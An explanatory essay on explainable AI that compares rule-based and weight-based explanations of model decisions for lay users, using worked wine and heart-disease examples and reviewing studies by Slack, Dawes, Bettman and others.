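# Rules or Weights: Which Explanation of a Model's Decision Do Lay Users Understand Better?

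## The same decision explained by rules and by weights

Explainable artificial intelligence tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. These models learn from past cases how to sort new ones, such as loan applicants into accept and refuse, or patients into high and low risk. When each case is a row of named attributes, such as income or blood pressure, two kinds of explanation are especially popular. A rule-based explanation (rules) names the thresholds at which the prediction changes. A weight-based explanation (weights) gives each attribute a number to multiply its value by, and the sum of the products determines the prediction. Researchers disagree about which kind is easier to understand for a lay user, meaning someone without training in machine learning or statistics who reads a model's decision or is affected by it.

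Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that a system needs no explanation when its mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that it works, as with postal-code sorting. Explanations are needed when the people who built a model could not fully specify what they wanted from it. A lender may want a "fair" loan model, for instance, without being able to define every kind of unfairness in advance. An applicant whom that model turns down can use an explanation to check whether the refusal was sound and to find out what to change before applying again. Both uses fail if the applicant misreads the explanation. An applicant who is wrong about which attribute was decisive may pay off a debt that had no effect on the decision.

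### A wine model in weights

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared the two forms on a model that predicts the quality of wine from its chemistry. Two of their attributes are enough for a small example with made-up numbers: alcohol, in per cent, and "vinegar taint", their plain name for acetic acid, in grams per litre. In weights, the example model looks like this:

score = 2 × alcohol − 20 × vinegar taint − 14

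The model predicts high quality if the score is positive and low quality otherwise. Bottle A has 12% alcohol and a taint of 0.4, so its score is 24 − 8 − 14 = +2, and the model predicts high quality. Bottle B has the same taint but only 10% alcohol, so its score is 20 − 8 − 14 = −2, and the model predicts low quality.

A weighted sum of this kind is a linear model, and linear regression is the standard way to fit one to data when the outcome is a quantity. In *Interpretation*, Molnar gives the standard reading of a weight as the change in the estimated outcome when the attribute increases by one unit. Here, one more percentage point of alcohol adds 2 to any bottle's score.

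When the outcome is one of two classes, the usual choice is logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability:

probability of high quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

LMU's *Generalized Linear Models*, a set of course slides, puts the usual cutoff between the classes at a probability of 0.5. This corresponds to a score of zero, so the reader can get a yes-or-no answer from the sign of the score without using the curve. If the wine formula is a logistic regression, bottle A has an 88% probability of being high quality and bottle B has a 12% probability.

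Probabilities are harder to reason about because a weight does not add a fixed amount to them. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues show this with two invented people, Alice and Bob, whose risk of some bad outcome is 10% and 25%. Both receive the same explanation, and both raise the same attribute by one unit. Its weight (about 1.61) multiplies their odds by five. Alice's risk rises to about 36% and Bob's to about 63%, so only Bob crosses the 50% threshold into the high-risk class. In a study with 36 participants, Dervovic and colleagues found that even skilled people could not reliably reproduce what small logistic models do from their weights.

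Leaving probabilities out of the display, as Rawshan and colleagues did, removes most of this trouble. Their weights came from a logistic regression, but participants saw only a table with each attribute's value, its weight (called a factor in the study), the product of the two, and a total. They learned that a positive total meant one type of wine and a negative total the other.

### The same decision in rules

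The usual carrier of rules is a decision tree. The reader starts at the top, compares one attribute with a threshold, follows the matching branch to the next comparison, and stops at a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree for the wine example:

- If alcohol is at least 11%, quality is high when vinegar taint is under 0.6, and otherwise low.
- If alcohol is below 11%, quality is high when vinegar taint is under 0.3, and otherwise low.

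Bottle A has at least 11% alcohol and a taint under 0.6, so it is high. Bottle B has less than 11% alcohol and a taint of 0.4, which is over 0.3, so it is low. Classifying each bottle took two comparisons and no arithmetic.

Molnar explains in *Decision trees* that AND links all the conditions along a path and that every case ends in exactly one leaf. One can therefore write any tree as a list of if-then rules, one per leaf, as *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) points out. The wine tree has four leaves, so it gives four rules, and no bottle can satisfy two of them.

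### Offsetting and thresholds

The two forms give the same answers for the earlier bottles, so choosing between them seems a matter of preference in those cases. They give different answers for Bottle C, which has 10.9% alcohol and a taint of 0.31.

| Bottle | Alcohol (%) | Vinegar taint (g/L) | Score | By weights | By the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 0.4 | +2 | High | High |
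| B | 10 | 0.4 | −2 | Low | Low |
| C | 10.9 | 0.31 | +1.6 | High | Low |

Under the weights, C scores nearly as high as A. It has 1.1 percentage points less alcohol, which lowers its score by 2.2 points, but its lower vinegar taint adds back 1.8. For every bottle, one extra percentage point of alcohol offsets an extra 0.1 g/L of vinegar taint, so a large enough strength in one attribute can offset any weakness in the other. Rawshan and colleagues made the same point in the tutorial for their weights, telling participants that a high vinegar taint would usually determine the prediction unless alcohol or sulphates were also high.

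In the tree, C narrowly misses two thresholds. Its alcohol is a tenth of a percentage point too low, which sends it down the stricter branch, and there its taint is 0.01 g/L over the limit. How narrowly it misses makes no difference to the result. The tree does let alcohol offset some taint, because the taint limit is twice as high for wines with 11% alcohol or more. But the limit rises only at that threshold, so a wine with 14% alcohol is allowed no more taint than one with 11%. In the formula, the extra alcohol would offset more taint.

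On a chart with taint on the horizontal axis and alcohol on the vertical axis, the border between high and low is a slanted line under the weights (alcohol = 7 + 10 × taint) and a series of steps under the tree. Some wines are therefore high only under the tree, and others only under the weights. For example, a wine with 11.2% alcohol and a taint of 0.55 is high under the tree but low under the weights, with a score of −2.6. A tree can approximate a slanted line more closely with more and smaller steps, but each step needs more leaves, which Molnar calls inefficient. A tree two comparisons deep has at most four leaves, and a tree three deep has at most eight.

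The jumps in a tree's predictions can look absurd to a user. Molnar imagines a tree that predicts house prices and splits at 100.5 square metres. The owners of a house enter 99 square metres and get €200,000. Then they remember a small storage room with a sloping wall, and are not sure how much of it counts. The prediction is still €200,000 at 100 square metres, but it rises to €205,000 at 101.

Still, a jump in the explanation is a flaw only if the model's output changes smoothly. If the model switches its answer at a threshold, a rule describes that switch correctly, while weights wrongly suggest a gradual trade-off. A plain weighted sum also cannot represent what statisticians call an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the tree, how much taint a wine may have depends on its alcohol content, but in the weighted sum, the weight for taint is −20 whatever the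 alcohol content.

### Stated outright or left to the reader

Rawshan and colleagues write that weights show which attributes have more influence but not how to change the decision, while rules give the thresholds at which the result will change.

A reader can still work out the turning points from the weights, but has to know to divide the score by each weight and then do the division. Bottle C's score is 1.6 above zero, so it stops being a high-quality wine if its alcohol falls by 0.8 percentage points (1.6 / 2) or its taint rises by 0.08 g/L (1.6 / 20).

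Readers also can't judge an attribute's importance from its weight alone. They need its range too, because the attributes come in different units. In the example, the weights are 20 for vinegar taint and 2 for alcohol, which makes taint look ten times as important. Across the ranges that Rawshan and colleagues showed their participants, alcohol varied by 2.7 percentage points and taint by 0.435 g/L. With these weights, the score changes by 5.4 points for alcohol and 8.7 for taint, so taint matters about 1.6 times as much.

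A tree shows the reader the thresholds and the order of the comparisons, and each leaf comes with a "what if": if the alcohol had been 11% or more, C would have been high. But the tree doesn't show the relative importance of the attributes. In Molnar's example, a tree predicts daily bicycle rentals from the temperature and the number of days since the records began. The drawing shows that both attributes play a part, but it took a separate calculation to show that the number of days was far more important. To tell whether a bottle reached its leaf narrowly or easily, the reader also has to go back up the path and measure the distance to each threshold.

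### Surrogates and fidelity

If the model that judges bottle C is itself a small tree or a weighted sum, the right explanation is the model itself. Usually, though, the model is something more complicated, such as a neural network, and the tree or formula is a surrogate, a simple model built to imitate the complex one and shown as its explanation.

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* set out an early method, in the mid-1990s, for building a decision tree that imitates a neural network. Their program, TREPAN, collects the network's classifications of the training examples and of further cases that the program generates. It considers at least 1,000 cases before each split, to avoid choosing a threshold from too few. It extends the tree first where the imitation could improve most, and stops when the tree has 15 comparisons. Craven and Shavlik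 then measured fidelity, the share of test cases on which the tree and the network gave the same classification. Across four datasets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% for recognising promoters, a kind of DNA sequence, to 95.9% for identifying the party of members of the US Congress from their votes.

The promoter tree was right about the DNA in 87.6% of cases (its accuracy), slightly more often than it agreed with the network it was supposed to explain (its fidelity). Craven and Shavlik established that their trees were comprehensible by counting the comparisons and symbols in them, without having any lay users read them.

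An explanation's fidelity limits how well a reader can use it to predict the model. Rawshan and colleagues trained a neural network on the wine data and chose test cases so that each surrogate, tree or weights, matched the network on 90% of them. A participant who applied the explanation perfectly would still have been wrong about the network one time in ten, and the tutorials warned that the explanation might not match. Two surrogates with 90% fidelity can also contradict each other, on up to a fifth of the cases if their errors never coincide. The two explanations contradict each other on Bottle C, so one of them must misrepresent the network's answer, and a person who follows that one correctly will get the answer wrong.

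The obvious remedy is a more detailed surrogate, and it has an obvious price. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) frames the choice as a minimisation. In words, the best surrogate is the one with the smallest value of

unfaithfulness to the model + λ × complexity

where complexity may be the depth of a tree, the number of rules or the number of attributes with a weight, and λ is the price that the designer puts on it. A high λ gives an explanation that is easy to read and more often wrong. No formula can supply the right λ, since that depends on how much complexity people can handle.

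### One explanation for all cases, or one for each

Another solution is to explain less of the model. A global explanation describes the model on all cases, and a local one describes it near a single case. Doshi-Velez and Kim connect the two with different needs. In their examples, a scientist who wants to know what governs galaxy formation needs a global explanation, and a person who wants to know why a bank rejected a particular loan needs a local one.

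Local surrogates are easier to fit accurately than global ones. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates this with a winding border between two classes. No straight line can follow the whole border, but one fits well within a small enough region, so a simple surrogate can reach high fidelity there. Rules and weights both have local versions, such as Anchors for rules and LIME for weights. However, a local explanation that holds near one bottle may be false for the next. *Context-Adaptive Inference* therefore recommends that designers report how they drew the neighbourhood and what share of cases has an acceptable local fit, and that they flag the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable.

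The wine formula and the wine tree are both global explanations, meaning that they cover every bottle. Rawshan and colleagues chose global explanations for their experiments because, they argued, people tend to reuse one set of rules across cases rather than form new ones each time. But *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users want from explanations, showed people decision trees and found that many of them looked mainly for the branch their own case was on. One participant, looking at a prediction about a house, said, "The only thing we need is to indicate my own position". Readers can also apply a formula with weights to a single case. For example, 21.8 − 6.2 − 14 is the wine formula worked out for bottle C alone.

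### Two tests of understanding

Researchers have to define understanding before they can test which form people understand better. Most experiments on rules and weights use one or both of two tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim defined in 2017.

In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and a case and predicts the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model would output, even if the model is wrong, so someone who answers from their own knowledge of wine can fail. To keep such knowledge out, Rawshan and colleagues relabelled high and low quality as "Type 1" and "Type 2". They also balanced the cases so that guessing would score 50%.

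Counterfactual simulation uses altered cases and has two versions that are easy to confuse. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, the person sees the case, the output and the explanation, and names a change that would produce a different output. Rawshan and colleagues used this version but allowed a change to only one attribute. For bottle B, the task would be to find a change that makes the model classify it as a high-quality wine. In the second version, used in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the experimenters change the case and the person predicts what the model will do with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also defines the test this way.

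The two versions of counterfactual simulation require different reasoning. In one, the experimenter specifies the change, such as lowering bottle C's taint from 0.31 to 0.29. With the tree, the reader sees that the taint is now under the limit of 0.3, so the wine is rated high. With the weights, the score rises from +1.6 to +2.0 and the rating stays the same. Either way, the reader is only doing forward simulation on a new bottle. In the other version, the reader has to find a change that works, which means reasoning backwards from the wanted result to an attribute and an amount. A person may be good at one task and poor at the other, so a result on "counterfactual simulation" is hard to interpret without knowing which version the experimenters ran.

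Experiments with these tests have produced conflicting results, and researchers have taken three positions. Some favor rules, arguing that readers can follow a path of plain comparisons quickly and correctly, and see at once where the result would change. Others favor weights, arguing that people already think in terms of factors for and against, so a few weights are easier to learn and apply to new cases. Rawshan and colleagues argue that neither form is better in general, because which works better depends on the task and on whether the data behave more like a sum or a set of thresholds.

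## The case for rules

People who favour rules argue that a decision tree is easy to read. The reader doesn't have to multiply or add anything, and needs only the conditions on a single path to reach the answer and see where it would change.

Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, argue for rules using the example of a heart patient, a 65-year-old woman with a normal heart scan, chest pain of the type "atypical angina", and one major blood vessel visible on an X-ray test. Their tree has three questions. The first is about the scan, and an abnormal result means high risk, whatever else is true of the patient. Hers is normal, so the reader moves on to the type of chest pain. Atypical angina means low risk, so the reader doesn't need the third question, which is about the blood vessels.

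Their logistic regression for the same disease looks like this:

score = −2.76 + 1.53 × sex − 1.91 × non-anginal pain − 2.12 × typical angina + 0.02 × blood pressure + 1.24 × vessels

The sex term is 0 because she is a woman, and the two chest-pain terms are 0 because she has neither type. With a blood pressure of 120, the value that fits the paper's result, her score is −2.76 + 2.40 + 1.24 = 0.88. This corresponds to a 70.7% probability of heart disease, so the model classifies her as high risk.

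Phillips and colleagues conclude that anyone can apply the tree "in the head", whereas the regression takes training to understand and usually a calculator to use. That overstates the need for a calculator, since a positive score already means high risk and the reader doesn't need to calculate the probability. But the reader still has to multiply each value by its weight and add the results.

The two models disagree about this woman because the blood vessel adds 1.24 points to her regression score, while the tree never reaches that feature. Without those points, her score would be −0.36, and the regression would also put her at low risk. Phillips and colleagues present the two as rival models of a disease, so the disagreement doesn't make either one a faulty explanation. But if a hospital used the regression and explained its results with this tree, the explanation would be easy to follow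 but wrong in her case.

Phillips and colleagues keep their trees short by having at least one answer to every question end the process. Ordinary trees can grow to dozens of questions, but a reader with a single case can skip most of them. According to *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025), a tree of depth d has at most 2^d − 1 comparisons, and at most d of them apply to any one case. A tree of depth six therefore has up to 63 comparisons, of which the reader makes at most six. Readers can't skip attributes in a weighted sum this way, because one they leave out could change the decision. Lists of rules have a similar advantage to trees, since readers can scan for the rule that applies and take its output, as *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) points out.

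One student whom Rawshan and colleagues interviewed classified a wine by checking its values against the thresholds in a decision tree. Alcohol was 13, above the threshold of 11, vinegar taint was below 0.56, and sulphates were 0.77, above 0.5, so the student concluded that "it should be Type 2".

### What the arithmetic costs

Psychologists measured the effort of such steps long before explainable AI became a field. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, trained seven adults to choose between job candidates using six prescribed strategies. In one, weighted adding, a person multiplies each of a candidate's ratings by an importance weight, adds the products, and picks the candidate with the highest total. In another, elimination by aspects, the person starts with the most important attribute, drops every candidate below its cutoff, and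 goes on to the next attribute until one candidate is left.

Bettman and colleagues estimated from the response times that a multiplication took about 2.2 seconds and an addition about 0.8. At those rates, a formula with six attributes and a constant would take about 18 seconds of arithmetic per case, and their participants only had to multiply small whole numbers. The estimate for a comparison was close to zero, but it is unreliable because comparisons and eliminations mostly occurred together in their problems. The gap between the strategies widened as the problems grew. With six candidates and four attributes, weighted adding took 154.5 seconds on average and elimination by aspects took 31.

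Elimination by aspects was faster than weighted adding but less accurate. Participants solved equally many problems with each strategy, but elimination by aspects accounted for 32.2% of all errors and weighted adding for 27.1%. A defender of trees could reply that people using elimination by aspects have to work out which attribute comes next, while a tree has the order built in. Still, the study had seven participants, who chose between job candidates, so it can't settle how well lay users understand a model.

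### The 2019 experiment

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, ran a much larger and more direct test. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants needed a high-school education but no knowledge of machine learning. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a basic addition problem and said they had made a full effort.

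Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. These were the models themselves, not surrogates, so differences in fidelity could not affect the results. Slack and colleagues trained the models on four artificial datasets with two, three or five attributes. They named the attributes with letters so that participants could not draw on outside knowledge. The data were simple enough for every type of model to reach 100% accuracy on test cases.

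Slack and colleagues first tested forward simulation by having participants run the model on a given input and answer yes or no, then changed one value slightly and asked for the new answer. They balanced the inputs so that random guessing would score 50% on either question.

| Correct, out of 930 | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running the model | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
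| Judging the altered input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

The tree's lead over logistic regression is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two were equally easy to run, a lead this large would have a probability of about 4 in a billion, even after correcting for the 28 tests that Slack and colleagues considered. The raw percentages also understate the difference, because people who guess are right half the time. If everyone who could not run a model guessed, about 54% of participants could run the tree and 27% the logistic regression.

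A fault in the survey cut off people who received either of two inputs for one of the trees, so the results for that tree cover only 30 of the 32 inputs. If everyone had got the missing two wrong, accuracy on the first question would still have been about 72%.

The second question is a weaker test than it may appear. The experimenters chose the change, so the result doesn't test the claim that a tree shows its reader where the answer changes. With a tree, participants could follow the path again. With logistic regression, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blank spaces for new ones. Someone who understood the weights could multiply the change by its weight and adjust the old total, but any mistake in the first worksheet would carry over.

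Participants also had the tree in front of them throughout, which matters because Rawshan and colleagues found trees harder to recall than to read.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also wanted to predict how hard a model is to follow without running a new study each time. They proposed counting the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. For a tree, each comparison counts as three operations (looking up the value, checking whether the node is a leaf, and taking a branch), and reaching the leaf adds two more. In their example, an input that reaches its leaf after five comparisons needs 17 operations, and one that takes ten comparisons in the same tree needs 32.

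Before collecting data, Slack and colleagues registered their predictions that more operations would mean more time and lower accuracy. Time did rise with the number of operations. Accuracy fell clearly for trees but showed no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks. One possible reason is that the study covered far fewer operation counts for logistic regression, since a given model needs the same number for every input, while a tree's count depends on the path. Slack and colleagues also suspect that some participants never understood the worksheets, so longer ones could hardly have lowered their accuracy.

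The count is therefore a reasonable guide to which paths in a tree are hard, but nobody can use it yet to work out how many comparisons are as hard as one weighted sum. It treats multiplying by −0.26 as equal to checking for a leaf, which a person does at a glance. Bettman and colleagues had already tested this kind of assumption. When their model assumed that every mental step took the same time, it explained 75% of the variation in response times, no better than a count of the items people had read. With a separate time for each type of step, it explained 84%.

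Researchers still measure interpretability with simple counts. For example, *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares methods by their number of decisions and treats fewer as more interpretable.

The trend in trees also limits the case for rules. People made more mistakes when they had to go further down a tree, so the advantage of reading only one path shrinks as the path gets longer. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that a small neural network may be easier to interpret than a very large tree.

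### A flowchart against a worksheet

I­n the tree condition, participants followed a flowchart. In the logistic regression condition, they filled in a worksheet. One worksheet had five attributes, with values such as −218 and −220, and participants had to multiply each by a number such as 0.2 or −0.09 (for one attribute, the number was 0). They then had to add up the products, add 0.02, and work out

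1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

The answer was yes if the result was above 0.5. The instructions suggested typing this expression into Google's search bar.

The last calculation was unnecessary, since the sign of the total already gave the answer. It may also have been the most off-putting part. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses to a survey in which people estimated the outputs of formulas and judged how they behave. They fitted a model to a score out of 100 that combines correctness with confidence. By their estimate, one more multiplication by a constant lowers the score by 0.9 points, and raising a constant to a power lowers it by 4.3. The fit is loose. They also recruited largely from universities and a maths forum, so lay users may struggle more. Slack's participants could use Google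 for the calculation, but they had to copy the expression correctly and enter the right total.

The neural network's results also suggest that the worksheet was part of the problem. Running the network took three pages of such sums, yet logistic regression did not clearly beat it on the first question (592 correct answers against 556). If the amount of arithmetic had been the main obstacle, the network should have been much further behind. Slack and colleagues suggest that the two scored alike because their worksheets were so similar. Some of the tree's lead over logistic regression may therefore be due to this particular worksheet.

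Weights can be much simpler to use. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes scoring systems, which are linear models whose weights are a few small whole numbers. People can use them to assess the risk of serious medical conditions quickly and without a computer. Comparing a tree with a scoring system would have come closer to testing rules and weights at their best.

Labelling the attributes with letters was a sensible way to keep out prior knowledge, but it also made the weights harder to use. Someone who sees a wine with a lot of alcohol and little vinegar taint can often guess that its score will be high without calculating anything. Some of Rawshan's participants did this, using on-screen bars that showed whether each value was high or low. But a person who has never seen another value of "a" can't tell whether −218 is high or low. Someone reading a tree doesn't have this problem,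 because −218 is below a threshold of −100 whatever "a" stands for.

### What a defender can answer

Despite the objection about the worksheet, anyone who wants the exact answer from weights still has to multiply and add. A rough judgement is least reliable when the total is close to zero, and one of Rawshan's participants found such cases hard to decide because "the exact math involved is too complicated for me". In these cases a small change in one attribute would reverse the decision, so they matter most to an applicant who only just missed a loan. A rough judgement would also not be enough for a defence lawyer who wants to check that a computer calculated a client's risk score correctly, an example given by Slack and colleagues.

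It is also not always possible to simplify the sums without damaging the model. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) reduced an equation that predicts loan defaults to a scorecard, which gives points for yes-or-no conditions such as "total interest received high". On a measure of how well a model picks out the defaulters, where guessing scores about 0.10, the equation with about seven attributes scored 0.885 and the scorecard 0.329. They set each cutoff at the middle of the data instead of searching for the best one, so a more carefully built scorecard might score higher. Their equation also multiplies powers of the attributes instead of adding up weighted values, so the loss may not be the same size for ordinary weights.

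Another argument for rules is that trees won overall in the study by Slack and colleagues, even though three of the four datasets had been rotated. Rotation presumably tilts the boundary between yes and no decisions, which suits weights better than a tree's steps.

Slack's experiment dates from 2019, and later work has not shown either kind of explanation to be better overall. In their 2026 review, Rawshan and colleagues describe the tree's advantage as a result "under their task representation", and they list studies that favour each side, including an experiment with Anchors in which rules did better on some tasks. Lumadjeng and colleagues asked 36 people how a stated condition would affect a prediction, and 92–100% of the answers were correct for all four forms tested: an equation, a verbal rule, a scorecard and a simple count of conditions. However, the question required no arithmetic,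 and nearly all the respondents were finance or risk professionals or AI researchers, not lay users. When asked which form they would use in practice, the finance and risk group chose the verbal rule 57% of the time, while the AI researchers chose the scorecard or the count 72% of the time.

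## The case for weights

A path through a tree explains one case but leaves out most of the model. Someone who follows bottle A through the wine tree learns that its vinegar taint had to be under 0.6 g/L, but could easily miss that the limit is 0.3 for weaker wines. People who favour weights want the reader to learn what holds for every bottle, namely that alcohol counts in a wine's favour, that taint counts against it, and that a given amount of one always offsets the same amount of the other.

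The sign of a weight shows whether an attribute raises or lowers the model's score, and the weight times the attribute's value shows by how much in a particular case. A model with six attributes needs six weights and a constant. A tree may test the same attribute at several thresholds, as the wine tree does with taint, so it can contain far more numbers than attributes. This may partly explain why Rawshan and colleagues found that rules were harder to recall than weights.

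Weights also specify how much of one thing makes up for a lack of another, which people find hard to judge unaided. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compares two applicants to graduate school, one with 750 on the GRE entrance exam and an undergraduate grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that a strong exam can offset weaker grades, but few know by how much. Dawes writes that among viable applicants, exam scores run from 500 to 800 and grades from 3.0 to 4.0. If a model rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and counts them equally, the first applicant gets 0.83 + 0.30 = 1.13 and the second gets 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30. The explanation for the first applicant is that the other's lead of 0.4 grade points outweighed their own lead of 70 exam points.

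When people disagree about a trade-off, weights give them something definite to argue about. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet. The answers came down to how well it stopped a person from firing back, how seriously it injured them, and how much it endangered bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each point. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman counted the three equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them or harm bystanders, and all parties accepted it. Dawes adds that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weighting would have led to one of those eight.

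The people in Denver set their own weights, while a loan applicant has to work with the model's weights. But the applicant doesn't always need the exact sum. Decades before explainable AI, psychologists had studied, in another form, how much a person loses by using weights roughly.

### Crude weights predict well

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes from the same information. The formulas did better. Their weights came from statistical methods such as regression, which find the best fit to past cases. In 1979, Dawes argued that even badly chosen weights beat expert judgement.

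In one of his examples, Dawes tried to predict how faculty members had rated 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). He used the students' exam scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. With regression weights, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings of students who had not been used to set the weights (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). With equal weights, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings, although Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 students.

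"Equal" here means equal after putting the attributes on a common scale. Otherwise, a grade average of 3.7 would barely count next to an exam score of 680.

Dawes and Corrigan had collected five such comparisons in 1974. Besides equal weights, they tried weights of random size, fixing only the direction of each attribute in advance. They also included "models of the judges", which are weighted sums fitted to an expert's judgements instead of to the outcomes.

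| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
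| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights predicted better than the average judge every time, and better than regression in three of the four studies that reported results for new cases. Regression fits its weights to chance patterns in the cases it learns from. According to Dawes, it needs 15 or 20 cases per attribute before its weights predict new cases better than equal ones. Einhorn and Hogarth had examined the same problem mathematically in 1975.

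The other reason is that a weighted sum changes little when its weights change. If two unrelated attributes, X and Y, are on a common scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are swapped.

The mathematics Dawes used for prediction also applies to someone who reads a formula carelessly. If the values follow a bell curve and the cutoff is at the average, a person who swaps the weights in X + 2Y will still get the formula's yes-or-no answer about 80% of the time. A person who forgets the weights' sizes and just adds X and Y will get it about 90% of the time. Mistaking a weight's direction matters much more, because someone who reads X + 2Y as X − 2Y will be right only about 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

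This is encouraging for readers who understand the weights only roughly, as long as they can tell a high value from a low one. Dawes also requires that a higher value of an attribute move the prediction in the same direction, whatever the values of the other attributes. An attribute that is best in moderation does not meet this condition.

Dawes's crudest formula predicts whether a couple is happy from how often they make love minus how often they argue. One partner in each of 42 couples kept count of both. Only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did, so the sign of the difference correctly classified 40 of the 42. In later studies, the difference correlated with happiness ratings at 0.40 among 27 people in Oregon and 0.81 among 28 couples in Texas. One of the Texans decided on a divorce after seeing the tally, and the count could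 have influenced the others too, since they may have rated their happiness only after keeping it.

Anyone can use this formula, but it is hard to classify as a rule or a set of weights, because it can also be written as an if-then rule: "If a couple argues more often than it makes love, predict unhappy."

### Short rules predict well too

The same ambiguity appears in a bankruptcy study that Dawes cites. Forty-three loan officers predicted which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. Regression correctly classified about 78% on new cases, and the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, correctly classified 80%. Dawes calls this last method the simplest possible linear model, but it is also a decision tree with one question.

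Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training*, defend short rules of this sort, including the trees that Phillips and colleagues build. They argue that ignoring information can improve predictions because a model with fewer quantities to tune fits fewer chance patterns in its data, which is close to Dawes's reason for equal weights. They report that such trees predicted as well as logistic regression in areas from medicine to economics when little information was available. Another short rule, "take the best", compares two options on the most reliable cue and moves to the next cue only if they tie. It beat more complex methods, including a neural network, in most of 20 decision problems.

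Wegwarth and colleagues also describe a direct comparison between simple weights and a simple tree. Doctors treating children with pneumonia need to know whether a particular bacterium is the cause, because that affects the choice of antibiotic. One tool gives points for the child's age and the length of the fever, which the doctor looks up in a table and adds. The other is a tree under which the doctor prescribes the antibiotic only if the child is over three and has had a fever for more than two days. The points identified 75% of the cases as high risk, and the tree identified 72%. Wegwarth and colleagues prefer the tree because a doctor can memorise it. That is reasonable given how close the results are, although adding two numbers from a table is not hard either.

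### The hospital comparison

The best-known argument for short rules comes from a rural hospital in Michigan. Its doctors sent about 90% of patients with suspected heart disease to the coronary care unit, according to Wegwarth and colleagues, but only a quarter of the patients in the unit had actually had a heart attack. Green and Mehr tried to improve these decisions with a pocket card that gave the probability of acute heart disease from a logistic regression on seven yes-or-no findings (*What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, 1997).

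In a year-long trial with 89 patients, Green and Mehr handed out the card one week and withdrew it the next. The odds that a patient went to the unit were practically the same in both kinds of week (a ratio of 1.05). But when they compared the trial with earlier admissions, they found that use of the unit had dropped at least six months before the trial began, after a talk about the card's formula. The odds of going to the unit had fallen by more than 80%. The doctors' decisions were now as accurate as the formula at its best, with or without the card. Green and Mehr suspect that the talk had taught the doctors which findings to look at.

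This inspired a tree with three questions. A patient whose electrocardiogram shows a certain change in the ST segment goes straight to the unit. Otherwise the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main complaint, and if it isn't, the patient goes to a regular bed. A third question, about further warning signs, decides the remaining cases. Wegwarth and colleagues report that the tree sent more of the heart attack patients to the unit than the formula did, and sent comparatively few patients there unnecessarily.

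The story is weaker evidence for rules than it sounds. The formula was built to predict acute heart disease in general, including unstable angina, but the comparison counted only heart attacks, which Green and Mehr considered a reasonable stand-in. The trial also had no group of doctors using the tree. Something besides the talk could also have changed the doctors' behaviour. In *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, an editorial in the same issue, Hagen (1997) doubted that the intervention was as simple as it looked, because the doctors had also received informal feedback on their cases for months.

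Most importantly for the choice between rules and weights, the card was a table of 54 probabilities and showed no weights. A patient whose main complaint was chest pain, with a clean electrocardiogram and no relevant history, had a 19% chance of acute heart disease. With every listed abnormality and a history of both a heart attack and nitroglycerin use, the chance was 90%. Wegwarth and colleagues write that doctors had to enter probabilities into a pocket calculator, but Hagen notes that the card made a calculator unnecessary. Many doctors disliked the instrument because they found it complex and opaque, but they were judging a table of results and might have reacted differently to a list of seven weights.

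Green and Mehr's own explanation fits the case for weights quite well. If the doctors had learned which findings matter and in which direction, and then matched the formula without calculating, they did what one would expect from Dawes's results.

### Predicting, resembling and explaining

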